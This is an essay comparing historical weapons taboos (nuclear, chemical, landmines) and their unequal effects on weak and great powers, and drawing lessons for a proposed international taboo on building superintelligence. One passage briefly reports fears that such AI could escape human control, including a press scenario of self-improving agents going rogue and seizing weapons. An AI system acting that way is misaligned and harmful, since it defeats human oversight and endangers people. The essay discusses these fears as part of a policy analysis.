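# Taboos that bind weaker states and exempt great powers, and what they imply for a stigma on superintelligence

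## What a taboo is and whom it binds

Governments have agreed to treat some technologies as off limits. The best-known cases are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and narrower ones include landmines and blinding lasers. Some of these prohibitions rest on treaties, others on little more than a shared sense that a decent state does not do such things. Many have constrained weak states more than strong ones. Campaigners now want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two countries nearest to building it, the United States and China, are also the two most powerful states in the world, so it matters whether a taboo can bind a great power.

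In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) uses nearly the same definition and complains that policy debates often apply the word to instruments that are not norms. Because a norm applies to actors with a particular identity, the definition allows different rules for different states. A norm can also exist while a strong state breaks it, so Finnemore and Sikkink measure norms separately from behavior. When the United States kept landmines in South Korea, for example, its officials felt obliged to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence of a norm against mines, since without one the officials would have had nothing to justify.

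A taboo is a norm so strong that breaking it seems shameful or unthinkable, not merely unwise. The standard example is the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons, whose history *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces. In the 1950s, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably gain conventional status. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Instead, a clear line formed between nuclear and other weapons, and people dreaded what might follow if it were crossed. Tannenwald says the taboo is the belief about using the weapon, not the record of non-use. Leaders were already speaking of a taboo in the early 1950s, when hardly any such record existed.

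Stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers the standing of whoever carries it. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, takes the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman and breaks the process into steps. Others label a state, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "them" from "us", and treat the labeled state worse. Her example of shaming that arguably worked is South Africa in its last years as a pariah; in Iran, she suggests, shaming may only have entrenched the government. A label alone can have little effect, as it has for many states called "rogue". The Corruption Perceptions Index ranks countries by how corrupt they seem, and the ranking even affects who gets development aid, but Adler-Nissen does not count it as full stigmatization, which requires loss of status and discrimination.

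### Unequal in text, in application, in enforcement

People who call a prohibition unfair to weak states may have quite different complaints in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

The text itself may set different rules for different states. The obvious modern case is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament and forbids them to every other party. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* (Herzog 2026) describes a much older case, the Second Lateran Council's 1139 prohibition on using crossbows against Christians. The inequality there concerned the target, so whether an archer broke the rule depended on whom he shot.

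Observers apply a taboo unequally when they judge the same act differently depending on who commits it. Japan and Iran have both enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states under the same articles of the NPT. Japan's program draws little alarm, while Iran's brought sanctions. Governments that defend the difference say the two acts were not the same, because Iran hid facilities from inspectors. Accusations of a double standard usually meet a reply of this kind, and the reply is sometimes correct, so anyone who alleges unequal application has to show that the conduct matched.

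Enforcement is unequal when only weak violators are punished. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons equally for all its parties. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any action. If one of these powers were caught with germ weapons, it might suffer real disgrace, but the Council could not punish it without its consent.

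These inequalities do not always occur together. The biological weapons ban has an equal text but is enforced unequally. In the case of uranium enrichment, the two countries are judged differently under a rule that does not distinguish between them. The NPT's text is unequal, but it obliges the five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, so other states can criticize them for failing to do so. A treaty banning superintelligence could therefore give every country identical duties and still lead to selective outrage, or to penalties that are never imposed on the United States or China.

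### Why anyone proposes a taboo on superintelligence

Since September 2026 the US government has used the word "superintelligence" loosely, for advanced AI in general, so an official statement about it may not be about what campaigners want to forbid, which is a system far beyond human ability across the board. Their main fear is that nobody could control such a system, and some of the people building advanced AI share it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has named two major risks: humans losing control of AI systems, and one person or company gathering too much power. *America versus China*, an opinion piece in Mint, describes a darker scenario in which AI agents that improve themselves go rogue and take over what humans now control, including weapons. It also gives the skeptic's answer that much of this talk assumes AI that does not yet exist,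 that capability does not by itself confer power, and that for now people using AI against one another is the greater worry.

Those who would forbid building superintelligence, and not just its dangerous uses, fear that its makers could not control it. If they are right, the makers could not decide after building it to hold it back, as a government can with a nuclear weapon, so the prohibition has to apply to development. This makes the nuclear precedent less encouraging, because the taboo that Tannenwald describes concerns use. It never entirely prohibited acquiring nuclear weapons or preparing to use them, and acquisition is where the NPT divides states into two classes. A taboo on building superintelligence would have to succeed at the stage where the nuclear order was most unequal.

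Those who want a ban also have a practical reason to use disgrace. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that international law and norms have no direct power to punish. No police force could close a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia against the wishes of the government there, so supporters of a ban need to influence governments from within or through their reputations.

Published calls for a ban go well beyond what advocates of caution within the industry want. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for pacing development so that safeguards can keep up, but Kumari notes that he explicitly says this does not mean halting model training. Amodei also wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China. President Trump rejects even the slower pace, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins."

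### Two countries

Very few countries could break such a taboo in the near future. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day), in figures that run to August 2026. Counts of notable models are less lopsided. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Britain, Canada, France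 and Hong Kong with one each. The web version gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, presumably because the underlying database keeps adding models. A University of Oxford study, covered in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, found specialized AI data centers in only 32 countries.

How close China stands to the United States depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and says that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, briefly matched the best American one in February 2025. Both gaps can be right, since a small difference in scores may take months to close, but the two sources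 disagree about whether China ever drew level. Private investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Quartz warns that this comparison leaves out a great deal of Chinese state money. China leads in researchers, with about 37% of the world's top AI researchers in Chinese organizations and 32% in American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China is thus a great power by any ordinary standard but still a distant second in hardware, so under a taboo it could find itself among either the privileged states or the accused.

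### The question, and the answer to beat

A stigma on superintelligence might restrain the United States and China, or it might spare them and mainly discredit others, such as a middle power that buys chips for a national AI program or a small company that publishes its model's trained parameters for anyone to run. Mint cites analysts at PitchBook, a financial data firm, who already call the big American developers' safety appeals "tactical market strategies" and expect audits and slower development to raise barriers against startups with open models. The analysts, who advise investors, are inferring a motive, and the appeals could have this effect even if they are sincere.

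Three views of unequal taboos are relevant here. The first is that taboos separate "civilized" states from the rest, as scholars have argued of the chemical weapons taboo, so the stigma falls on states already held in low regard. The second is that great powers have special responsibilities, and that other states accept their privileges as legitimate as long as the great powers fulfill those responsibilities. The third is that weaker states and popular movements can turn a stigma against a great power until others see that power as deviant.

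All of these answers have to improve on a blunter one from realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest. Realists say that strong states obey no taboo against their interest, and that what looks like moral restraint is prudence. As Tannenwald summarizes it, this implies that any tradition of not using nuclear weapons would reflect the interests of the states that own them.

Some survey evidence supports the realist side. *Atomic Aversion* reports an experiment in which Americans showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and few signs of regarding it as unthinkable. They were far more willing to use the weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying critical targets. Those who objected seemed to do so mainly for fear of setting a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies. This undermines the idea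 of a deep public taboo, but it is weaker evidence about presidents and generals, who make the decisions. The worry about precedent also fits poorly with pure realism, since it assumes that one state's conduct changes what others consider permissible.

In Tannenwald's history, by contrast, the United States opposed the nuclear taboo for years because it wanted to keep its claimed right to rely on the weapons. Pressure for the taboo came from a worldwide antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb. A tentative taboo had begun to form before the strategic stalemate of the 1960s gave the superpowers their own reason to want one. If that is right, the strongest state of the time failed to stop a norm it disliked, though it is harder to prove that the norm then changed what that state did. *Nuclear Shibboleths* adds that the usual contest between "rationalist" and "normative"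 explanations is too crude, because it lumps together cost and credibility, which are different reasons for not using a weapon, and overlooks disputes between states over what a norm requires. A realist explaining a given case should therefore specify which interest led to the restraint.

So restraint here means that a state wanted a capability, could have had it, and went without it, partly because of the stigma. A government that drops a useless weapon does not show restraint, and neither does a country that trains no frontier models because it has no specialized data centers. Nor does a state that builds the forbidden thing in secret, since its secrecy may show that it fears disgrace, but the fear did not stop it. The stigma need not be the only cause, because decisions of this size rarely have just one. It is enough that the state would probably have chosen otherwise without it. The best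 evidence is what officials told each other in private about how the act would look, along with what they gave up to avoid it. Public justifications are weaker evidence because they can show that a norm exists even while the conduct continues, as with the Korean landmines.

American nuclear policy in the 1950s easily meets most of the test. Senior officials wanted to treat tactical nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, and the United States had them but did not use them. The dispute is over the last part of the test, the motive. Tannenwald argues that the taboo induced restraint even where deterrence did not operate.

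A taboo on superintelligence is harder to test for, because nobody yet knows whether or when anyone could build it. The evidence has to come from earlier training runs or releases that a developer wanted, had the chips and money for, and gave up. A developer that stopped only because it feared its own model or a lawsuit was being prudent or obeying the law. Its decision counts as evidence of a taboo only if it stopped at least partly because it expected others to find the project disgraceful.

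## Taboos as a mark of "civilized" states

Disgrace depends on the judgment of others, and in the nineteenth century a few European governments that called themselves the civilized nations judged everyone else. Before they would deal with another state as an equal, they examined how it ran its courts and fought its wars. Some critics of arms control think that prohibitions on weapons still work this way. In their view, people who call a weapon barbaric are also labeling some states as barbarians, so a taboo that falls on weak states has not failed.

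### The test for membership

Gerrit Gong reconstructed the European test in his 1984 book *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society*. Prott's (1987) review in the Sydney Law Review lists the five requirements Gong found in the test's most developed form. A civilized state guaranteed life, dignity, property and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners. It had a fairly efficient bureaucracy and some ability to defend itself. It followed international law, including the laws of war, and its courts gave foreigners and natives the same justice. It maintained permanent diplomatic relations. It also largely conformed to the customs of states already accepted as civilized, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows).

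Gong considered the reasoning circular because liberal Europe supplied the norms, and a country that did not follow them was by definition uncivilized. *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* notes that nobody codified the criteria and that Europeans generally judged others by whatever form of government prevailed in Europe at the time. Gong compared meeting the standard to joining a club, but E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* points out that a state that failed to meet it also faced condemnation for its "uncivilized" conduct.

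A state judged uncivilized faced legal penalties too. In China, Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire, Europeans claimed the right to live under their own consuls' law until local courts met European standards. They wrote this privilege into what became known as the unequal treaties. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 by threatening to bombard the city, and that treaty and its supplement imposed fixed low tariffs on China and exempted British subjects from Chinese courts. The standard of civilization let Europeans present a concession obtained by force as a reasonable precaution against bad courts. Lawyers used the same standard to defend outright colonization, according to *The 'Standard of Civilization' in World Politics*.

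Because the word "civilized" was vague, an ambitious outsider could also use it. Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, describes how Japanese elites used international law against China during the war of 1894–95 as part of their campaign for full membership among civilized states. Ten years later Japan sank a Russian fleet at Tsushima. *Das Mass der Zivilisation*, from the Berlin cultural center HKW, repeats a Japanese diplomat's supposed remark afterwards that Japan had proved itself "at least your equal in scientific butchery" and Europe had promptly accepted it. The story may be apocryphal, but it illustrates an awkward feature of the standard, which rewarded skill with modern weapons while requiring civilized states to limit their use.

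The vocabulary of "civilized" states fell out of favor after 1945, when self-determination opened membership in international society to nearly all peoples. Gong thought human rights or modernity might replace it. The old words remain in the law on poison gas.

### How gas became uncivilized

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asks why chemical weapons carry a moral stigma that many other weapons do not. Genealogy, a method he takes from Nietzsche and Michel Foucault, means tracing how people put a moral category together without assuming that its present purpose explains its origin. Price finds a good deal of accident in the taboo's history, along with domination and resistance.

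The accident came in 1899, at the first Hague Peace Conference, where the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. In an interview for an American history program, BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price calls the ban "almost a throwaway", since nobody had such projectiles and delegates lost nothing by it. The United States refused to join, then and again in 1907, but one member of its delegation noticed that others were already inclined to attach "odium" to the American position. The ban drew on a much older prohibition on poison, which the conference renewed almost without discussion. One study that Price cites traces the older rule to medieval monarchs, who disliked poison because rivals so often used it to kill monarchs.

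The 1899 declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. Such clauses were common in treaties on the laws of war, and China, Japan, Persia, Siam and the Ottoman Empire all attended the conference, which complicates critics' reading of the declaration as a rule for an exclusive group of states. But colonized peoples could not sign it. The debate over expanding bullets shows how some delegates thought about these peoples. Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, argued that a civilized soldier stops when an ordinary bullet hits him, whereas a "savage" keeps coming.

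In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than projectiles. German officials later argued that gas was more humane than bayonets and high explosive. By the end of the war every major army on the Western Front was using it, and the taboo might well have died there. It survived partly because the Treaty of Versailles, which forbade Germany to make poison gas in 1919, referred to its use as already prohibited. American diplomats reused the wording in a treaty signed in Washington in 1922, adding that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned such weapons. That treaty never came into force because France didn't ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the phrase and did. A restriction that the victors had imposed on a defeated enemy thus became a statement of what civilized people believe, made by states that had used gas against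 one another seven years earlier.

Propaganda also helped, unintentionally. The US Chemical Warfare Service publicized the horrors of its own weapon, and in March 1921 the *New York Times* reported that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. By 1926 members of the service were playing down the danger. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's revulsion on hysteria and propaganda, though some of it had come from his own allies.

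The 1925 Geneva Protocol was less absolute than its language suggests. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* explains that the great powers, apart from the United States and Japan, ratified quickly but reserved the right to retaliate with gas and did not consider themselves bound in a war against a non-party. They could also keep making and storing gas.

### Ethiopia, Iraq and the poor man's bomb

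Colonial wars tested whom the taboo on gas protected. Spain gassed rebels in the Rif mountains of Morocco in the 1920s. In 1935 and 1936 Italy used mustard gas on a much larger scale against Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol by then, so Italy could not excuse itself with a reservation about non-parties. It appealed instead to the standard of civilization. Before invading, it had told the League of Nations that Ethiopia, where slavery persisted, had no claim to equal membership.

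Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, denounced the gas attacks in 1936, so Europe was not simply indifferent. Still, the US military denied that gas used against a wholly unprepared enemy in a colonial war held any lessons, and governments did not conclude that the prohibition had collapsed among themselves. According to Price's notes, Britain ignored reports that Japan was gassing Chinese forces. But when rumors of gas came out of the Spanish Civil War in 1936, British diplomats immediately investigated and warned of grave consequences, though the only reported use was of tear gas. A civilizational boundary would explain the stronger reaction to Spain, but so would distance, since the British expected gas bombs to fall on London in the next war and had reason to discourage the use of gas nearby.

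Iraq used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s and then against its own Kurdish citizens. Price wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2013 that governments largely ignored this. He says their response fitted the pattern since the First World War, in which gas was unacceptable between industrialized states but quietly tolerated elsewhere. He also points out in the BackStory interview that Iraq denied using gas and, unlike Germany, never defended it as humane. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, conceded that Iraq had used gas, but he excused it by saying that Iran had started it and did not defend the weapon itself.

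Iraq's treatment is a problem for the simple critical view. If taboos exist to mark the uncivilized, Iraq should have been an ideal target. But many governments did not want Iran to win the war, and that seems to have mattered more. The outcry came over Libya instead. In *Behind the Chemical Weapons Campaign* (1989), a fiercely partisan article in MERIP's magazine on the Middle East, Diana Johnstone complains that the Reagan administration drew the world's attention away from gas that Iraq had demonstrably used and to an alleged gas factory at Rabta. Libya's government had sponsored terrorism, which gave others a reason to fear it that had nothing to do with culture. But no treaty then in force prohibited production, so a Libyan plant was as legal as an American one, and the United States was building up a new generation of chemical weapons at the time.

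By this time politicians and journalists were calling chemical weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb", a nickname that stigmatizes both the weapon and its likely owners. A US senator used it at a hearing in 1984, warning that such arms were cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones. Arab governments responded to it at an international conference on chemical weapons in Paris in January 1989. Aziz said that Israel had both nuclear and chemical weapons and that a ban on chemical weapons should go with a ban on nuclear ones. Johnstone thinks that observers too readily took this for the position of the whole Arab world. Most of the other Arab governments, she says, did not oppose a chemical ban and mentioned nuclear weapons to embarrass the states that had them. They objected more seriously to the division of states into responsible and irresponsible ones. Libya's delegate asked for agreements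 "free of all discrimination", and Tunisia's foreign minister observed that the rich countries held by far the greatest means of mass destruction.

This is the resistance that Price's genealogy describes, and its results were mixed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids all its members to make or hold chemical weapons and makes no exception for powerful states. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. But the effort to link the chemical ban to nuclear disarmament failed, and Egypt stayed out of the convention, citing Israel's nuclear arsenal.

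### Nuclear orientalism

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists, makes a similar charge about the bomb. *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (Gusterson 1991) starts from how people in the West talk about poorer countries that seek weapons the West already has. A 1999 article gave the argument its best-known form, and *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006) restates it for policymakers. Gusterson borrows from Edward Said, who argued that Western writers had long described the East as their own opposite, impulsive and treacherous rather than rational and honest. Nuclear orientalism applies the same habit to arsenals, dividing countries into those that can be trusted with the bomb and those that cannot. Gusterson finds it on the left as well as the right. Kenneth Adelman, an official under Reagan, worried about "some miserable Third World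 country". Hans Bethe, a physicist revered for his work on disarmament, wanted weapons in the hands of "more responsible countries" as a deterrent.

Gusterson compares four common arguments against the spread of nuclear weapons with the record of the countries that make them. One argument is that poor countries cannot afford the weapons. After India's first test, in 1974, a Washington official said he could not see how it would grow more rice. Gusterson grants that such remarks are not necessarily wrong. But in the 1990s the United States spent 4% of its national product on its military, against India's 2.8%, while some 36 million Americans lived below the poverty line. American leaders had also always told taxpayers that nuclear weapons were a bargain compared with conventional forces, which, if true, would be true for India as well.

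Another argument is that deterrence would be unstable between poorer rivals. Analysts said that India and Pakistan were so close together that missiles could arrive within minutes, whereas American and Soviet leaders had half an hour to think. Gusterson replies that the half hour applied to land-based intercontinental missiles, while submarines could fire from just off the coast. By the 1980s, accurate missiles with several warheads each had also given both superpowers a reason to launch early in a crisis, before their own missiles were destroyed. This is a good correction to a flattering memory of the Cold War, but it doesn't establish how safe South Asia is.

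People also doubt that newer nuclear states have the technical skill to keep their weapons safe. This is an awkward criticism for American officials to make, given their own country's safety record. In 1966 an American bomber collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. Two years later, another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs aboard.

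The last argument concerns political maturity. In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Gusterson quotes an arms control analyst who expected public opinion to restrain democracies such as Japan and Sweden but to matter little in many developing countries. Yet Britain, France and the United States all decided to build the bomb without public debate. Richard Nixon told congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead within 25 minutes. When India tested in 1998, a leading American analyst attributed the tests to domestic politics and national pride, although India borders nuclear-armed China.

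These comparisons weaken the claim that Western states have earned their weapons by good character. They give much less support to the idea that more arsenals would be harmless, and Gusterson himself concludes that everyone should give the weapons up. An arms controller could accept all four rebuttals and still oppose every new nuclear state, because more arsenals mean more chances of an accident or a miscalculation. That argument doesn't depend on judging any state's maturity, and it applies equally to the arsenals that already exist.

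"Orientalism" is also an imperfect name for what Gusterson describes, because trust seems to follow alliances and rank at least as closely as culture. Japan is an Asian country, and the West trusts it to enrich uranium. Russia kept its weapons in the 1990s, yet Western writers who had treated it as a disciplined rival began to describe a chaotic state that might lose track of its warheads. Lower-ranked states also rank others. War Prevention Initiative's *Indian/U.S. Nuclear Weapon Discourse Share Beliefs of Superiority* summarizes research in which American officials treat India as potentially irresponsible, while Indian officials take much the same attitude to other countries' programs. Indian decision-makers saw China's bomb as part of great-power rivalry and Pakistan's as the weapon of a habitual troublemaker. Japan had talked about China in a similar way a century earlier.

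Mathur (2020), in *Civilizational Discourses in Weapons Control*, extends the charge from particular weapons to arms control as a practice. She argues that specialists concentrate on new technologies and the details of agreements, and so rarely examine the colonial and racial ideas they inherited with the subject. She declines to prescribe new standards of civilization because she sees dangers in any attempt to rebuild the nuclear order, even a well-meant one. Her position is consistent, but it gives a negotiator little help. Any prohibition needs a definition of unacceptable conduct, and her warning does not distinguish a definition that ranks peoples from one that only rules out an act.

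### Was gas simply useless?

Military historian Bret Devereaux offers a different explanation, which would make most of this history unnecessary. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), he argues that strong armies gave up gas because it does not work for them. Since the First World War, the best armies have relied on concealment and rapid movement, and gas slows an attacker by contaminating the ground he wants to cross. It is also cheap to defend against. A good mask and suit together cost about $500, less than a soldier's rifle, while nothing a soldier can wear will stop a large bomb. When cultists released about five liters of sarin in the packed Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed 12 people, so an army would need tons of it in the open. Gas remains useful to weak armies fighting other weak armies, and it has been used in such conflicts, including the Iran–Iraq war and Syria.

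Devereaux's best evidence is that the United States and Russia refused to join the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, weapons their armies expected to need, but agreed to destroy their chemical stockpiles. He concludes that great powers allow a ban once they no longer have a use for the weapon, and may then enforce it on smaller states.

Price describes how the United States pressed for a ban on gas at Washington in 1922 and Geneva in 1925 while acknowledging that it would "undoubtedly give up a material advantage". This looks like real restraint, although the Senate did not ratify the Geneva Protocol for another fifty years. The evidence from the Second World War is harder to interpret. Price says that Roosevelt's opposition to gas held back funds for it, that German officers thought themselves badly prepared for similar reasons, and that each side therefore expected to do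 worse in a gas war. If he is right, the taboo helped make gas look unattractive. But the combatants stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of it, and Devereaux finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with the German army outside Moscow, held back a war-winning weapon out of scruple. Price concedes that luck played a part. Late in the war, American restraint toward Japan was weakening and racist propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to the public, but the war ended before anyone acted on this.

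Usefulness probably explains more of the strongest armies' behavior than Price allows. It explains less about why diplomats wrote "civilized" into the treaties or why a rumor from Spain mattered more to Britain than reports from China. Devereaux and the critics agree about which armies bear the burden. A rule that takes little from rich armies and deprives poor ones of a cheap weapon has unequal effects, whether snobbery or calculation motivated it.

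Price has never concluded that the taboo should be abandoned. In his 2013 article, written after a sarin attack in Syria had killed about 1,400 people, he answered writers who asked why that attack should matter more than the 100,000 deaths from bullets and bombs. He agreed that gas is not clearly a worse way to die and that condemning it makes "conventional" killing look more acceptable. But no government had acted in response to the conventional deaths, while the gas attack led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and promise to give up its chemical weapons. He argued that anyone who thinks the taboo does harm has to show that governments would have done more about the other killing without it, and he saw no evidence of that.

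The logic seems right, since a rule with an ugly history can still save lives. But Syria became a worse example than Price hoped. Its government used sarin again in 2017, and Devereaux judges that Assad correctly gambled that the outrage would not isolate him further. The taboo hurt Assad less because he had little standing left to lose, so stigma has a limited effect on a state that others already treat as an outcast.

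### What to expect of a new taboo

The gas precedent suggests that governments will agree most easily to forbid something nobody yet has, and will define it narrowly. Germany argued that a ban on gas shells did not cover gas released from cylinders. In Vietnam, the United States used tear gas and defoliants and maintained that this was not chemical warfare. Under a taboo on superintelligence, a great power could similarly argue that its own system was not superintelligence.

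If the critics are right, outsiders will also judge a superintelligence project more by who is building it than by the system itself. Comparable projects would look prudent in one country and reckless in another, and middle-ranking states would adopt the approved vocabulary to improve their position, as some already do with "responsible AI". Outsiders would judge accidents the same way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *From “Soviet” to “Japanese” nuclear disasters* (2026) describes how blaming Fukushima on Japanese culture suited the nuclear lobby, because it took pressure off the industry. After an AI disaster abroad, American or Chinese developers would have the same motive to blame the foreigners who caused it.

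Gas was cheap, so prohibiting it deprived weak states of a weapon within their reach, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model. The critical view therefore implies that the stigma will attach to whatever poorer states and smaller companies can do, such as running openly published models or buying chips, and that it will do so more strongly as costs fall. This view would be wrong if governments that depended on the United States or China for protection or trade condemned that country's project as harshly as they would condemn the same project elsewhere.

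## Special responsibilities of great powers

A defender of unequal rules can concede that the gas taboo has an ugly history and still argue that somebody has to keep order among states. In this view, great powers have extra rights because they take on extra duties, and other states tolerate the arrangement because they benefit from it. A weak state can object when a great power neglects its duties, but not to the inequality itself, which is part of the arrangement.

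### Rights in return for duties

Hedley Bull made the classic case for the special responsibilities of great powers in his 1977 book *The Anarchical Society*. He argued that states form a society even though no government stands over them, because they share some interests and recognize common rules. Diplomacy, international law, the balance of power and the great powers help to hold that society together. Bull thought a great power needed a first-rate army, and that its own leaders and other states had to regard it as having special rights and duties. He therefore did not count Napoleonic France or Nazi Germany as great powers in the full sense.

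The main right is a say in any question that affects the peace of the whole system. In return, a great power has to adjust its policies to the job of managing that system. Mostly it manages relations with the other great powers, by preserving the balance among them, heading off crises and keeping wars limited. It also uses its influence over smaller states, alone in its own region or together with the other great powers. Bull did not claim this was just. He warned that great powers could not spell out their privileges in full without antagonizing everyone else. To keep their position, they had to avoid flagrantly disorderly acts and satisfy some demands for change.

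By 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate had set aside a treaty limiting strategic arms. That year, Bull argued in *The Great Irresponsibles?* that neither superpower still behaved like a responsible manager. He was applying his own theory that a great power weakens its claim to special rights when it neglects its duties.

These privileges also have a legal form. Simpson's *Great powers and outlaw states* (2004) traces how international law has accommodated great powers since the early nineteenth century, even though all states are formally equal under it. The book also covers how international law has regulated "outlaw states", those it places outside the law-abiding community. His later essay *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* repeats his definition of "legalised hegemony", which exists when minor powers recognize a powerful elite's superior status "as a political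 fact" and that status gives the elite constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Members of the elite treat one another as rough equals.

Recognizing a political fact is a low standard of consent, because a state can do it without thinking the fact is right. The essay also cites a much higher standard from the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, who wrote in 1938 that under hegemony a feeling of oppression has turned into "joyful subordination". Smaller states' acceptance of the United Nations Charter in 1945 comes closer to the low standard. The Charter affirms the sovereign equality of all members but gives five of them a veto in the Security Council. Australia and other smaller states tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference, but the great powers made clear that there would be no United Nations without it, and the smaller states signed. Smaller states had refused a similar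 bargain at The Hague in 1907. Brazil's delegate, Ruy Barbosa, led the resistance to a world court on which great powers would always have had a judge while other states took turns, and the conference could not agree on how to appoint the judges. Simpson calls the principle behind that resistance "extreme equality".

### Claiming a responsibility and having others accept it

Richard Price, who wrote the genealogy of the gas taboo, wrote *Special Responsibilities* with five other scholars. Its second chapter, *Special responsibilities in world politics* (Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, 2012), discusses how states claim such responsibilities, ascribe them to others and distribute them. The book opens with Barack Obama's visit to China in November 2009. Beside President Hu Jintao, Obama named nuclear proliferation, climate change and economic recovery as problems that neither country could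 solve alone. He was claiming a responsibility for the United States and assigning one to China that it had not necessarily sought.

According to Walt's (2013) review, *Special Responsibilities* argues that strength alone cannot fully explain why some states take on special responsibilities or why other states let them. Acceptance by other states turns a strong state's capability into usable influence, and a state may have that acceptance on one issue but not on another. Governments accepted the NPT's two sets of obligations, though they have argued over them ever since. Their agreement to "common but differentiated responsibilities" on climate change has been fragile, because rich countries caused most of the problem but cannot solve it without China and India. In global finance, so much now depends on markets and private firms that it is no longer clear whether anyone is responsible.

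The six also say that these responsibilities ought to fall to the states and non-state actors that can do most for the people most vulnerable to a danger. This standard is more demanding than Bull's, since it starts from the needs of the vulnerable rather than from what keeps the great powers at peace. It could also apply to a company.

Stephen Walt, a realist, doubts that the concept of special responsibilities explains much. He suggests that the United States and Russia may have cut their nuclear arsenals because they accepted a responsibility to do so, or simply to save money and steady their relations. He also notes that leaders sometimes claim special responsibilities to exempt their country from norms that weaker states have to follow. Walt thinks states cooperate most readily when the strongest see it as in their own narrow interest. His doubt about the arsenals is hard to answer,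 because duty and self-interest produce the same behavior when both favor the same policy. Telling them apart would require a case in which a great power kept a promise against its own interests.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to a dangerous technology, the defense of inequality needs four premises:

1. Only a few states can cause the harm, or prevent it.
2. The fewer states hold the capability, the lower the risk.
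3. The holders accept duties toward everyone else and carry them out.
4. The other states consent.

If all four conditions hold, a few states may keep what the others give up. Without the requirements of duties and consent, the argument would justify any safe monopoly, including one that a conqueror had seized.

Few states can build a new technology at first, but the number usually grows. Fewer holders plausibly mean less risk, though the realist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make their owners more cautious. Weaker states consent to unequal rules more often than critics of the great powers tend to admit. Nearly every state has joined the United Nations and the NPT, and though many felt pressure to join, they also wanted the benefits of membership.

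The premise that great powers fulfill their duties fails most often. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) argues that the United States has consistently violated the leading role it claims, while China, which many Americans accuse of undermining the economic order, has become one of its major supporters. The nuclear powers have still not fulfilled the promise they made more than half a century ago to pursue disarmament. This is partly because weaker states usually accept their restrictions at once, and inspectors can check on them, whereas the great powers' duties tend to be vague and to apply later, when nobody can enforce them.

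### The Baruch Plan

The United States claimed stewardship of the atomic bomb early. Three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Harry Truman said that Americans had to make themselves "trustees of this new force", and that October he called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust". In June 1946 his representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a plan to hand this responsibility to an international authority. The authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every dangerous atomic plant, license the safer plants, and send inspectors anywhere. Violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

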